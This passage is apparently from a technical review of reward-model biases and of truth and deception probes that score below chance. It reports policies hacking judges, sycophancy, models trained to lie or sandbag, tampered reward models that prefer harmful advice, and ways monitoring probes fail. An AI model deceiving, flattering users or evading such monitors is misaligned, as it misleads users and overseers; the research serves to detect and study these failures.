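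This choice is based on a bound on how much true reward the final policy loses compared with a policy trained on the true reward. The bound multiplies the corrected judge's remaining error on the graded sample by a coverage factor, which is large if the final policy could often produce outputs that the sample almost never contains. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case coverage factor. In a simplified model with *K* bad outputs that together have probability ε, it needs on the order of *K* log *K* grades, while sampling from the base policy needs about 1/ε times as many.

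The researchers tried this on clinical notes that Qwen3-4B wrote from doctor-patient conversations. A judge model scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the policy to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and graded eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions based on those grades. The figures below are for 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

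| | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained after grading ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Trained after grading envelope samples | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases. With ordinary notes, quality fell as the score rose, so the slope between checkpoints was negative, but with envelope samples it was slightly positive. The gain over the untrained model was tiny, so the envelope samples mainly prevented damage.

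The difference was larger in the sycophancy task, where the judge rewards agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the policy's rate of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 grades of ordinary outputs left the rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, and ordinary samples gave the correct one 97% of the time, so collecting a grade for every answer took more than 14,000 ordinary samples, compared with about 450 envelope samples.

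That experiment computed the optimised policy exactly from the two answer probabilities, so it didn't test whether reinforcement learning on a full language model would behave the same way. The method also assumes the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify. Envelope sampling may also miss large errors in the judge's scores for outputs that even the judge-trained policy almost never produces.

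## When do reward models prefer the worse answer?

A policy can only exploit errors that its reward model makes. Researchers can look for those errors by measuring the reward model's pairwise accuracy on answers of known quality, without training a policy. Many of the errors they find come from the preference data.

### How style gets into the score

For each training pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is

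−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss smaller. A pair costs 0.05 if the chosen response leads by three points and 3.05 if it trails by three. The loss depends on which response won and not on why it won, so any feature that is more common among winners can gain weight.

Length is one such feature. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer response is preferred in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. At 63%, a reward model that could detect only which response is longer would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53 points higher, which correctly expresses a 63% chance that it is preferred. But best-of-*N* selection uses only the order of the scores, and this model ranks the longer response first in every pair, including the 37% in which the shorter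 one is preferred.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such tendencies in 2,500 response pairs from a dataset that the AI company Skywork assembled for training reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The researchers then tested four reward models trained on that dataset, along with three language models acting as judges. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature, such as length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the feature, so GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each pair. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

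A reward model can strongly prefer a feature and still usually agree with people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, so their accuracy on those pairs was below 50%. With 100 pairs per feature, an accuracy slightly below 50% is weak evidence of a reversal. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but the language-model judges chose them 75 to 85% of the time.

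On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The reward model therefore relied on features that people slightly disliked. Its choices could still have agreed with people's overall, because these two averages are compatible with any correlation from −0.97 to +0.88 between the two sets of choices.

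### A test that sets style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RM-Bench*, to separate the two influences. One example asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, so the reward model ranked the longer wrong answer above the correct one.

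The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, including most of the wrong ones, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger language model. For chat, the researchers inserted a factual error into a correct answer and had people check it. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong. The safety questions are either harmful requests that a model should refuse or harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, which it should answer.

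Each correct and each wrong answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists). This makes nine pairings per question.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
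| **Correct answer detailed and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

The more elaborate answer is correct in easy pairs and wrong in hard pairs. A reward model that ignored correctness and always favoured the more elaborate style would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model of 2024 by overall accuracy, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on hard pairs. A weaker model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, responded almost entirely to style, scoring 87.0% on easy pairs and 15.5% on hard ones.

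### Hard accuracy in 2026

Some untreated reward models still scored below 50% in measurements published in 2026, though most of the models tested used older base models or older data. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's 2024 preference data, and its hard accuracy averaged 42.4% over five training runs. The table compares this model with the 2024 leader.

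| Domain | Skywork (2024), hard | Gemma (2026), easy | Gemma (2026), normal | Gemma (2026), hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.9% | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 30.7% | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics | 28.4% | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Safety, should answer | 89.6% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Safety, should refuse | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Average | 46.6% | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

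The models' average accuracies on hard pairs, 46.6% for Skywork and 42.4% for Gemma, are only slightly below chance because they combine opposite results. Both models clearly tended to prefer the worse answer in chat, code and mathematics, and the better answer in safety. Without safety, the averages would be 31% for Skywork and 27% for Gemma.

Safety is different because one answer refuses and the other complies, and a reward model detects that difference regardless of formatting. In mathematics, the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single slip. The reward model then ranks the answers by style, as in the earlier case of candidates that vary little in quality. This is clearest in code, where the Gemma model's easy and hard accuracies add up to 102%, against 120% in chat. If a reward model ignored correctness, the sum would be about 100%, because each hard pair is an easy pair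 with the styles exchanged. The styles differ less in code, where detailed answers are only about a quarter longer than concise ones, but even that difference is enough to make the model prefer the wrong answer when it barely detects the bug.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured five reward models before applying their correction. They also collected human votes in which preference and style conflict.

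| Reward model, untreated | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Human votes against style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

Only two of the five models score below 50% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and the mean across all five is 52.5%. On the human votes, four of the five score far below 50%. Part of that gap may come from how the votes were selected. People sometimes vote carelessly, and keeping only votes that went against style would also keep many careless ones. All five models score above 50% on a third test, JudgeBiasBench, which covers a wider range of biases.

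The RM-Bench figures in the two tables are probably not comparable. In 2024, Liu, Yao and colleagues gave chat, code, mathematics and safety equal weight and reported 45.1% for InternLM2-7B, compared with 58.3% in the newer paper. Weighting their results by the number of questions in each domain gives 58.1%, because nearly three quarters of the questions are in mathematics and safety, where this model did well. The same reward model can therefore appear reversed or better than chance depending on the weighting. Within chat and code, it was reversed, at 20.0% and 22.8%. Weighting by the number of questions would raise the Gemma model's score from 42.4% to 46.0%.

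An average over difficulty levels can hide a reversal too. InternLM2-7B averaged 49.7% in code over all nine pairings, but it scored 76.3% on easy pairs, 50.0% on normal pairs and 22.8% on hard pairs. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such averages for newer reward models that write out an evaluation before choosing. The best of these reaches 76.1% overall and 63.2% in code. That is an improvement, but an average of about 63% could still come from 90% on easy pairs, 65% on normal pairs and 35% on hard pairs.

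A reward model that scores below 50% on hard pairs does not necessarily make a policy worse. RM-Bench creates its hard pairs deliberately, while candidates that one language model writes for the same prompt often share a style and so resemble normal pairs. When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against the untreated RM-Mistral-7B, the weakest model in their table, the average response grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the responses and found more unnecessary verbosity, but its quality rating hardly changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

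### When the bias changes direction

Developers of newer reward models try to remove length bias from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found that some of these efforts had overcorrected.

One experiment measured how often reward models scored a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. The correct answer was either similar in length to the wrong one (both averaged under 200 words) or a wordier version of about 480 words. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse with the wordy version because they penalised the extra words, and sometimes scored the shorter wrong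 answer higher.

Some of the models in the 2024 results had a similar bias. One, trained on a preference dataset called Nectar, scored 63.6% on RM-Bench's hard pairs in mathematics but 32.1% on the easy ones. The "easy" pairs are the ones where a bias towards brevity favours the wrong answer. High accuracy on the hard pairs is therefore reassuring only if accuracy on the easy pairs is also high.

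The audit also found that all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an expression of doubt. This penalises caution that would help a reader who might otherwise trust the answer. Adding such doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases, and two of them did so more than half the time. One of these two, from the research institute AllenAI, agreed with wrong users in 58% of cases and with correct users in 99.6%. A test set in which users are usually right would hardly reveal the problem.

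### When the reward model itself changes

In all of these tests, the reward model stays the same and the inputs change. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct answer scores 4.48 whatever it is compared with, and the ranking is wrong only because the other answer has more of something the model rewards. The model still ranks pairs correctly when the correct answer also has the style it rewards. Further training can also cause a reversal, by changing the scores the reward model gives to the same inputs so that it misranks pairs it used to rank correctly. In the earlier formula, changing the inputs changes how the shortcut varies with the target, while further training changes the signal's weights.

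*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) studied the second route in two of Skywork's newer reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. Skywork had trained both on 26 million preference pairs. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the labels inverted, so that the harmful answer counted as better. As a control, they fine-tuned on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one counted as better. They tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training pairs.

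The table gives the share of pairs in which the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test pairs | Original | Politeness control | Medical fine-tune | Financial fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

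That the models learned the inverted labels is no surprise, since that is what the training rewarded. What matters is that the reversal spread to legal, sports and other advice that the fine-tuning data didn't contain. The Qwen-based model behaved similarly, at 91.5% and 95.7%. (For the Llama-based model's financial fine-tune, the paper elsewhere gives 95.5% instead of 97.6%, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

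Scores on a standard benchmark would not have caused much alarm. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to find the best of four answers, the Llama-based model's overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial fine-tune and to 78.5% after the medical one. Both scores are still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9%. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but remained above 85%. Puri and Prakash point out that developers often download open reward models and use them unchanged, so someone could publish a tampered one that looks nearly as good as the original.

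Results on eight open-ended questions suggest that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm, which would explain why they reversed on advice but still scored well on RewardBench 2. The questions come from earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful data makes it misbehave more broadly. After the financial fine-tune, the model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs for a question about a husband and 68% for one about making a quick buck, both of which resemble requests for advice. It did so in only 18% of pairs for a question about ruling the world and 3% for one about historical figures. Sound answers still scored higher on most of the questions, but by much less than before, and their average lead over all eight fell from 31.8 points to 0.7. The same fine-tune therefore reversed the signal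 on advice but only weakened it on topics less like advice.

### Compression and rotation

Puri and Prakash also examined what had changed inside the models. A reward model of this kind computes its score by multiplying the activations at the last token of the response, *h*, by a fixed list of weights *w*, called the scalar head:

*r* = *w* · *h* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*h*‖ cos α.

Here α is the angle between the activations and the head. An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and for activations of equal length, a smaller angle means a higher score. In the original Llama-based model, sound answers averaged 77.9° to the head and harmful ones 92.8°, a gap of 14.9°.

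| Llama-based model | Angle between sound and harmful answers | Gap in favour of sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6° | 14.9° |
| Politeness control | 4.0° | 1.2° |
| Harmful fine-tunes | about 3.5° | −1.1° to −1.4° |

First, the activations for sound and harmful answers moved close together, so their scores did too. This compression also happened in the politeness control, which still scored sound answers higher in more than 90% of pairs, so compression alone doesn't cause a reversal.

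The second change, a rotation, occurred only with the harmful labels. The head hardly moved, but the activations for harmful answers ended up about one degree closer to it than those for sound answers. A shift this small can reverse nearly every pair because compression has already removed most of the gap. On the advice pairs, sound answers led by 37 points before fine-tuning, and harmful answers led by only about 3 points on average afterward.

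The order of events fits this account, since most of the gap closed before preferences reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had shrunk by about 70%, but the Llama-based model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs with medical training and 3% with financial training. Puri and Prakash don't claim that compression is necessary, and one of their comparisons shows that preferences can shift without it. They trained ordinary language models on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The Llama model then assigned higher likelihood to the harmful answer in 67 to 71% of pairs, up from 25%, while its activations for the two kinds of answer moved further apart.

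The control wasn't perfectly neutral, because its politer answers also tended to be vaguer and more reassuring, like the harmful ones. This may explain its 9.5%. Nearly all the results come from single training runs on two reward models from the same company. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy against the reversed models, so they haven't shown that such a policy would start giving harmful advice.

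## Why do truth and deception probes sometimes score below chance?

Puri and Prakash reversed two reward models by training them on inverted labels, but a truth probe can reverse even when all its training labels are correct. If truth always coincides with some other property in the training data, the probe may track that property instead, and its scores then reverse on new data where the two disagree.

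### Fitting a truth probe

Researchers build a truth probe in the same way as the cyberattack probes described earlier, but from statements labelled true or false. They usually take the activations at the last token, because only there can they depend on the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit a separate probe at every layer. They subtract the layer's average activations from those of each statement, which leaves a list of numbers *h*. They then choose weights *w* so that

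P(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ is the one that turns score differences into probabilities in a reward model. The weights *w* are called the layer's truth direction. Some researchers skip the fitting and use the average activations of the true statements minus the average of the false ones.

Only the labels connect this procedure to truth. If another property matches the label on every training statement, a perfect fit is equally good evidence that the probe detects that property.

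### Negated statements

Adding the word "not" to statements is enough to reverse some probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and trained it on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B for plain statements on several subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They tested it on plain statements about a subject left out of training, then on negated statements about the same subject, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the share of statements the probe classified correctly.

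| Layer (of 60) | Facts, plain | Facts, negated | Companies, plain | Companies, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right. Five of the six probes did worse than that. A drift in the scores doesn't explain this, because if the probes still ranked true statements above false ones, even the worst threshold would label every statement the same way and be right about half the time. The reversal is clear for facts and weaker for companies.

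Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy on negated statements rose above 50% for every probe, but only to between 53% and 63%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in general.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) identified a candidate for such a feature. They found two directions in several language models that separate true statements from false ones. Activations along the general direction are higher for true statements, with or without a "not". Activations along the polarity-dependent direction are higher for true statements without a "not" and for false statements with one. For statements about which country a city is in, this means that activations along the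 polarity-dependent direction are higher when the city is in the country named, whether or not the statement contains a "not".

| Statement | True? | Is the city in that country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

The two columns of answers match for plain statements and differ for negated ones, so a probe trained only on plain statements can learn either property or a mixture of both.

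A small model shows when the mixture reverses. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain *G*τ along the general direction and *P*τπ along the polarity-dependent one, plus the same amount of random noise in every direction. On plain statements, the best linear probe weights the two directions by *G* and *P*, so its average score is

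(*G*² + *P*²)τ on plain statements, and

(*G*² − *P*²)τ on negated statements.

The probe reverses on negated statements if *P* is larger than *G*. This is the covariance condition from earlier, with *G*² and *P*² as the weights on the target and the shortcut. The shortcut's correlation with truth is 1 on plain statements and −1 on negated ones, so the signal reverses whenever the shortcut has more weight than the target.

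If the training data contain equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the shortcut doesn't correlate with truth, and the best probe gives it no weight. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this idea by learning the two directions separately. The conference abstract reports 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more realistic ones, but an online summary of the paper gives 94% and 95%, so the benefit for realistic lies is uncertain.

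In the discussion of that summary, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture that happens to match truth in the data but would reverse on, for example, French text. The respondent conceded that this can't be ruled out, because nobody can test every possible shift. But the direction carried over to new topics, new types of statement, and text that ended in different punctuation.

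### The reversal depends on the layer

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, an almost complete reversal, while probes from the middle layers ranked the statements well.

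The relative strength of the two directions changed over the same layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share.

If we take these shares as *P*² and *G*² in the small model, then at layer 7 the average gap between true and false negated statements is (10 − 38)/(10 + 38) = −0.58 times the gap for plain statements. If the scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 on plain statements would have an AUROC of about 0.04 on negated ones. The small model therefore predicts a reversal about as strong as the one in the experiment.

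The early layers seem to represent the association between Paris and France before later layers take the "not" into account. Poulis and colleagues similarly conclude that the language model hasn't computed truth at that stage. They also point out that Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, where the two directions happened to be equally strong. They think the pair of directions reflects a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal way of representing truth.

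Accuracy on plain statements would give a developer no reason to choose layer 20 over layer 5. The best layer also depends on the task. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements that require counting several cities, probes could read truth only in later layers.

### Lies that the user asked for

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested how well probes transfer between many kinds of truth. It used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. It also introduced two datasets of unusual lies. In the sycophancy set, the model changes its answer to a science question because a supposed expert prefers another one. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as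 the lie.

Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on new examples from their training domain. Probes for any of the five ordinary types also worked on the other four. But a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth.

The labels explain part of this reversal. In the expectation-inverted set, the honest statements are the false ones, so a probe that had learned only to score false statements higher would get an AUROC near 0 on ordinary truth. The actual probe must have learned something more complex.

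In the other direction, probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, which is near chance. A probe that detected literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that detected whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would have scored near 1, so these probes evidently did neither reliably.

A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best probe for that domain. The activations therefore contained a direction that works across all of them, but training on one domain didn't find it. When the researchers removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left, most of these probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. High accuracy in one domain therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a general direction.

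Sycophancy weakened the probes without reversing them. Before chat training, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. After chat training, they scored 0.59 with the 8-billion model and 0.62 with the 70-billion one. Chat training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods.

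### Comparing probes by their scores

One might expect two probes to agree if their weights point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity introduced earlier, which is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) · √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)).

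Here *w*_A is the weight vector of a probe trained on another domain, *w*_B is the weight vector of a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data.

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) on two features with variances of 100 and 1. The probes rank most cases alike because they give the same weight to the high-variance feature and opposite weights only to the low-variance one. Their Mahalanobis similarity reflects this, at (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The plain cosine, (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, wrongly suggests that they give opposite answers.

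Real activations have this problem on a larger scale. Each Llama-3.3-70B activation consists of 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Differences between probes along the thousands of other directions lower the plain cosine but have little effect on their scores. For most pairs of domains, the plain cosine was close to zero whether the probe transferred almost perfectly (0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or poorly (0.60 from sycophancy to definitions).

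Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 95%, while plain cosine similarity explained as little as 1%.

The paper leaves a theoretical account to future work, but the covariance condition suggests why the similarity works. The probe trained on the test domain separates true from false almost perfectly there, so its scores can stand in for the truth labels. The similarity is then roughly the correlation between the other probe's scores and the truth labels, and that probe reverses when the correlation is negative.

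The formula also allows transfer to be asymmetric. Swapping the training and test domains changes Σ but not the two sets of weights. The same two probes can therefore have almost unrelated scores on expectation-inverted lies but opposed scores on ordinary statements.

A developer can't use Mahalanobis similarity to detect a reversal in an unlabeled domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labels from that domain. With labels, the developer could measure the AUROC directly. The similarity is more useful for explaining why a probe does or doesn't transfer.

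### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu studied the same ambiguity in the game mentioned earlier, where a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and a rival the false one. The system prompt states the bit and randomly assigns a letter to each value, for example L for 0 and K for 1. The user then asks for the bit, and the model answers with one letter. The random assignment prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting which letter comes next.

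The truth label is the secret bit, and the prescribed-answer label is the bit that the rules of the game require. If the secret bit is 1, both labels are 1 with an ally, but with a rival the truth label is still 1 while the prescribed answer is 0.

Fitting a probe for truth on ally rounds therefore uses the same activations and labels as fitting one for the prescribed answer. Both produce the same weights, which could be described as detecting either property. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between candidate labels perfect aliasing. It also occurs in plain statements, where the label for truth always matches the label for whether the city is in the named country.

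On rival rounds, this probe's AUROCs under its two names must add up to one, because the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Switching from one label to the other swaps the positive and negative cases, which makes every correctly ordered pair incorrect and every incorrectly ordered pair correct.

An AUROC of 0.006 as a truth probe is thus an AUROC of 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer. The algebra doesn't determine whether *a* will be high or low, so Jayabahu had to measure it. He compared probes fitted only on ally rounds with probes fitted on both ally and rival rounds, using the true bit as the label in both cases. The scores below are AUROCs for the true bit on new rival rounds, using the final layer.

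| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally rounds | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
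| Mistral-7B, fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The right-hand column shows that the true bit was readable in every model, even where the other probe had reversed. A below-chance score from a truth probe therefore doesn't prove that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

Fitting on both kinds of round makes the two labels disagree, so the probe has to separate them. It also increases the number of examples from 350 to about 700, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes fitted on equal numbers. His results show that the bit is readable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

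The last two models instead learned to tell allies the truth but give rivals the same bit every time, which was false in about half the rounds. Their ally-fitted probes didn't reverse. This would make sense if the reversed probes mostly followed the answer the model was about to give. Jayabahu didn't test that directly, and neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted the scores across all his experiments.

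The reversal appeared in the later layers, unlike the one caused by "not". In the Llama model that always lied to rivals, the ally-fitted probe was perfect at layers 10 to 13 but had fallen to 0.000 by layer 18. Poulis and colleagues used the same family of model and found that the polarity-dependent direction was still as strong as the general one at layer 12. The best layers for avoiding one reversal may therefore be poor for avoiding the other.

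### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare two prompts or two versions of a model by fitting a new probe for each. A difference in scores can also come from the probes, though researchers may conclude that the model represents truth differently.

Jayabahu tested this by giving 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals to the same unmodified Llama-3.1-8B. He used one wording as a reference and compared two kinds of probe on the other 14. For each of the 14, he trained a refitted probe on ally rounds under that wording. He trained the frozen probe only once, on ally rounds under the reference wording.

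The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival rounds, depending on the wording, but the frozen probe scored at least 0.875 with all 14 wordings. The refitted probes' low scores therefore don't show that the model's representation of truth reversed. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival rounds. Both had classified every held-out ally round correctly, so testing on ally rounds could not have shown which one to trust.

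The model's behaviour didn't explain the differences between refitted probes either. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals almost equally often, in 80.3% and 80.5% of rounds, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe isn't always better. Jayabahu also made a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit, for example by checking which of two queues is longer. Probes fitted on both kinds of round in the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 in this version, while probes refitted for it reached 1.000. A frozen probe is useful for checking whether the representation changed, while a refitted one shows whether the information is still readable.

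### How far the game generalises

Jayabahu considers the main limitation of his positive result to be that the system prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. The version in which the model must work out the bit partly addresses this. In Gemma, probes fitted on both kinds of round stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Probes fitted on ally rounds reversed less strongly in this version, scoring 0.285 in one Qwen model that lied to rivals in 64% of rounds. Jayabahu tried three times to train a reliable deceiver on this version by reward, and all three attempts failed.

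A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. When Jayabahu added the accurate probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

Fitting a probe on both kinds of round requires examples of deception with known answers, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. All the main experiments use one game with one-letter answers. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused the below-chance scores in other people's studies.

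### Most deception probes only get weaker

Many deception probes have a milder form of the same ambiguity, because their labels describe the instruction a model received, while their developers want to know whether the model is lying. The developers tell a model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, insert the same true fact as its reply in both cases, and train the probe to detect which instruction the model received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe is applied only to "The blue whale is the", without the word that would make the statement true or false.

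Jayabahu gives a formula for how often these two labels agree when a model writes its own answers and gets both instructions equally often:

½[(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive],

where *d* is the rate of lying under each instruction. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. In a model that always obeys, they agree every time, and the aliasing is perfect.

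Despite this ambiguity, deception probes usually keep some of their accuracy on new data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on evaluations (sandbagging). In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared five probes on two other sets of deceptive replies. Natarajan and colleagues used ten test sets.

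| Study | Model | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 |
| | | Insider Trading Report | 0.706 |
| | | Sandbagging | 0.606 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | Both sets pooled, worst probe | 0.571 |
| | | Both sets pooled, best probe | 0.722 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Average of ten sets | 0.689 |
| | | Lowest of the ten (MASK known facts) | 0.374 |

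Only the last of these, the score on the MASK dataset, is below 0.5. MASK puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know. When the researchers retrained the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure, its score on MASK rose to 0.697. They chose those instructions after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic.

The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. This supports Jayabahu's warning about refitting, because probes for the same model and behaviour can differ greatly depending on how researchers trained them.

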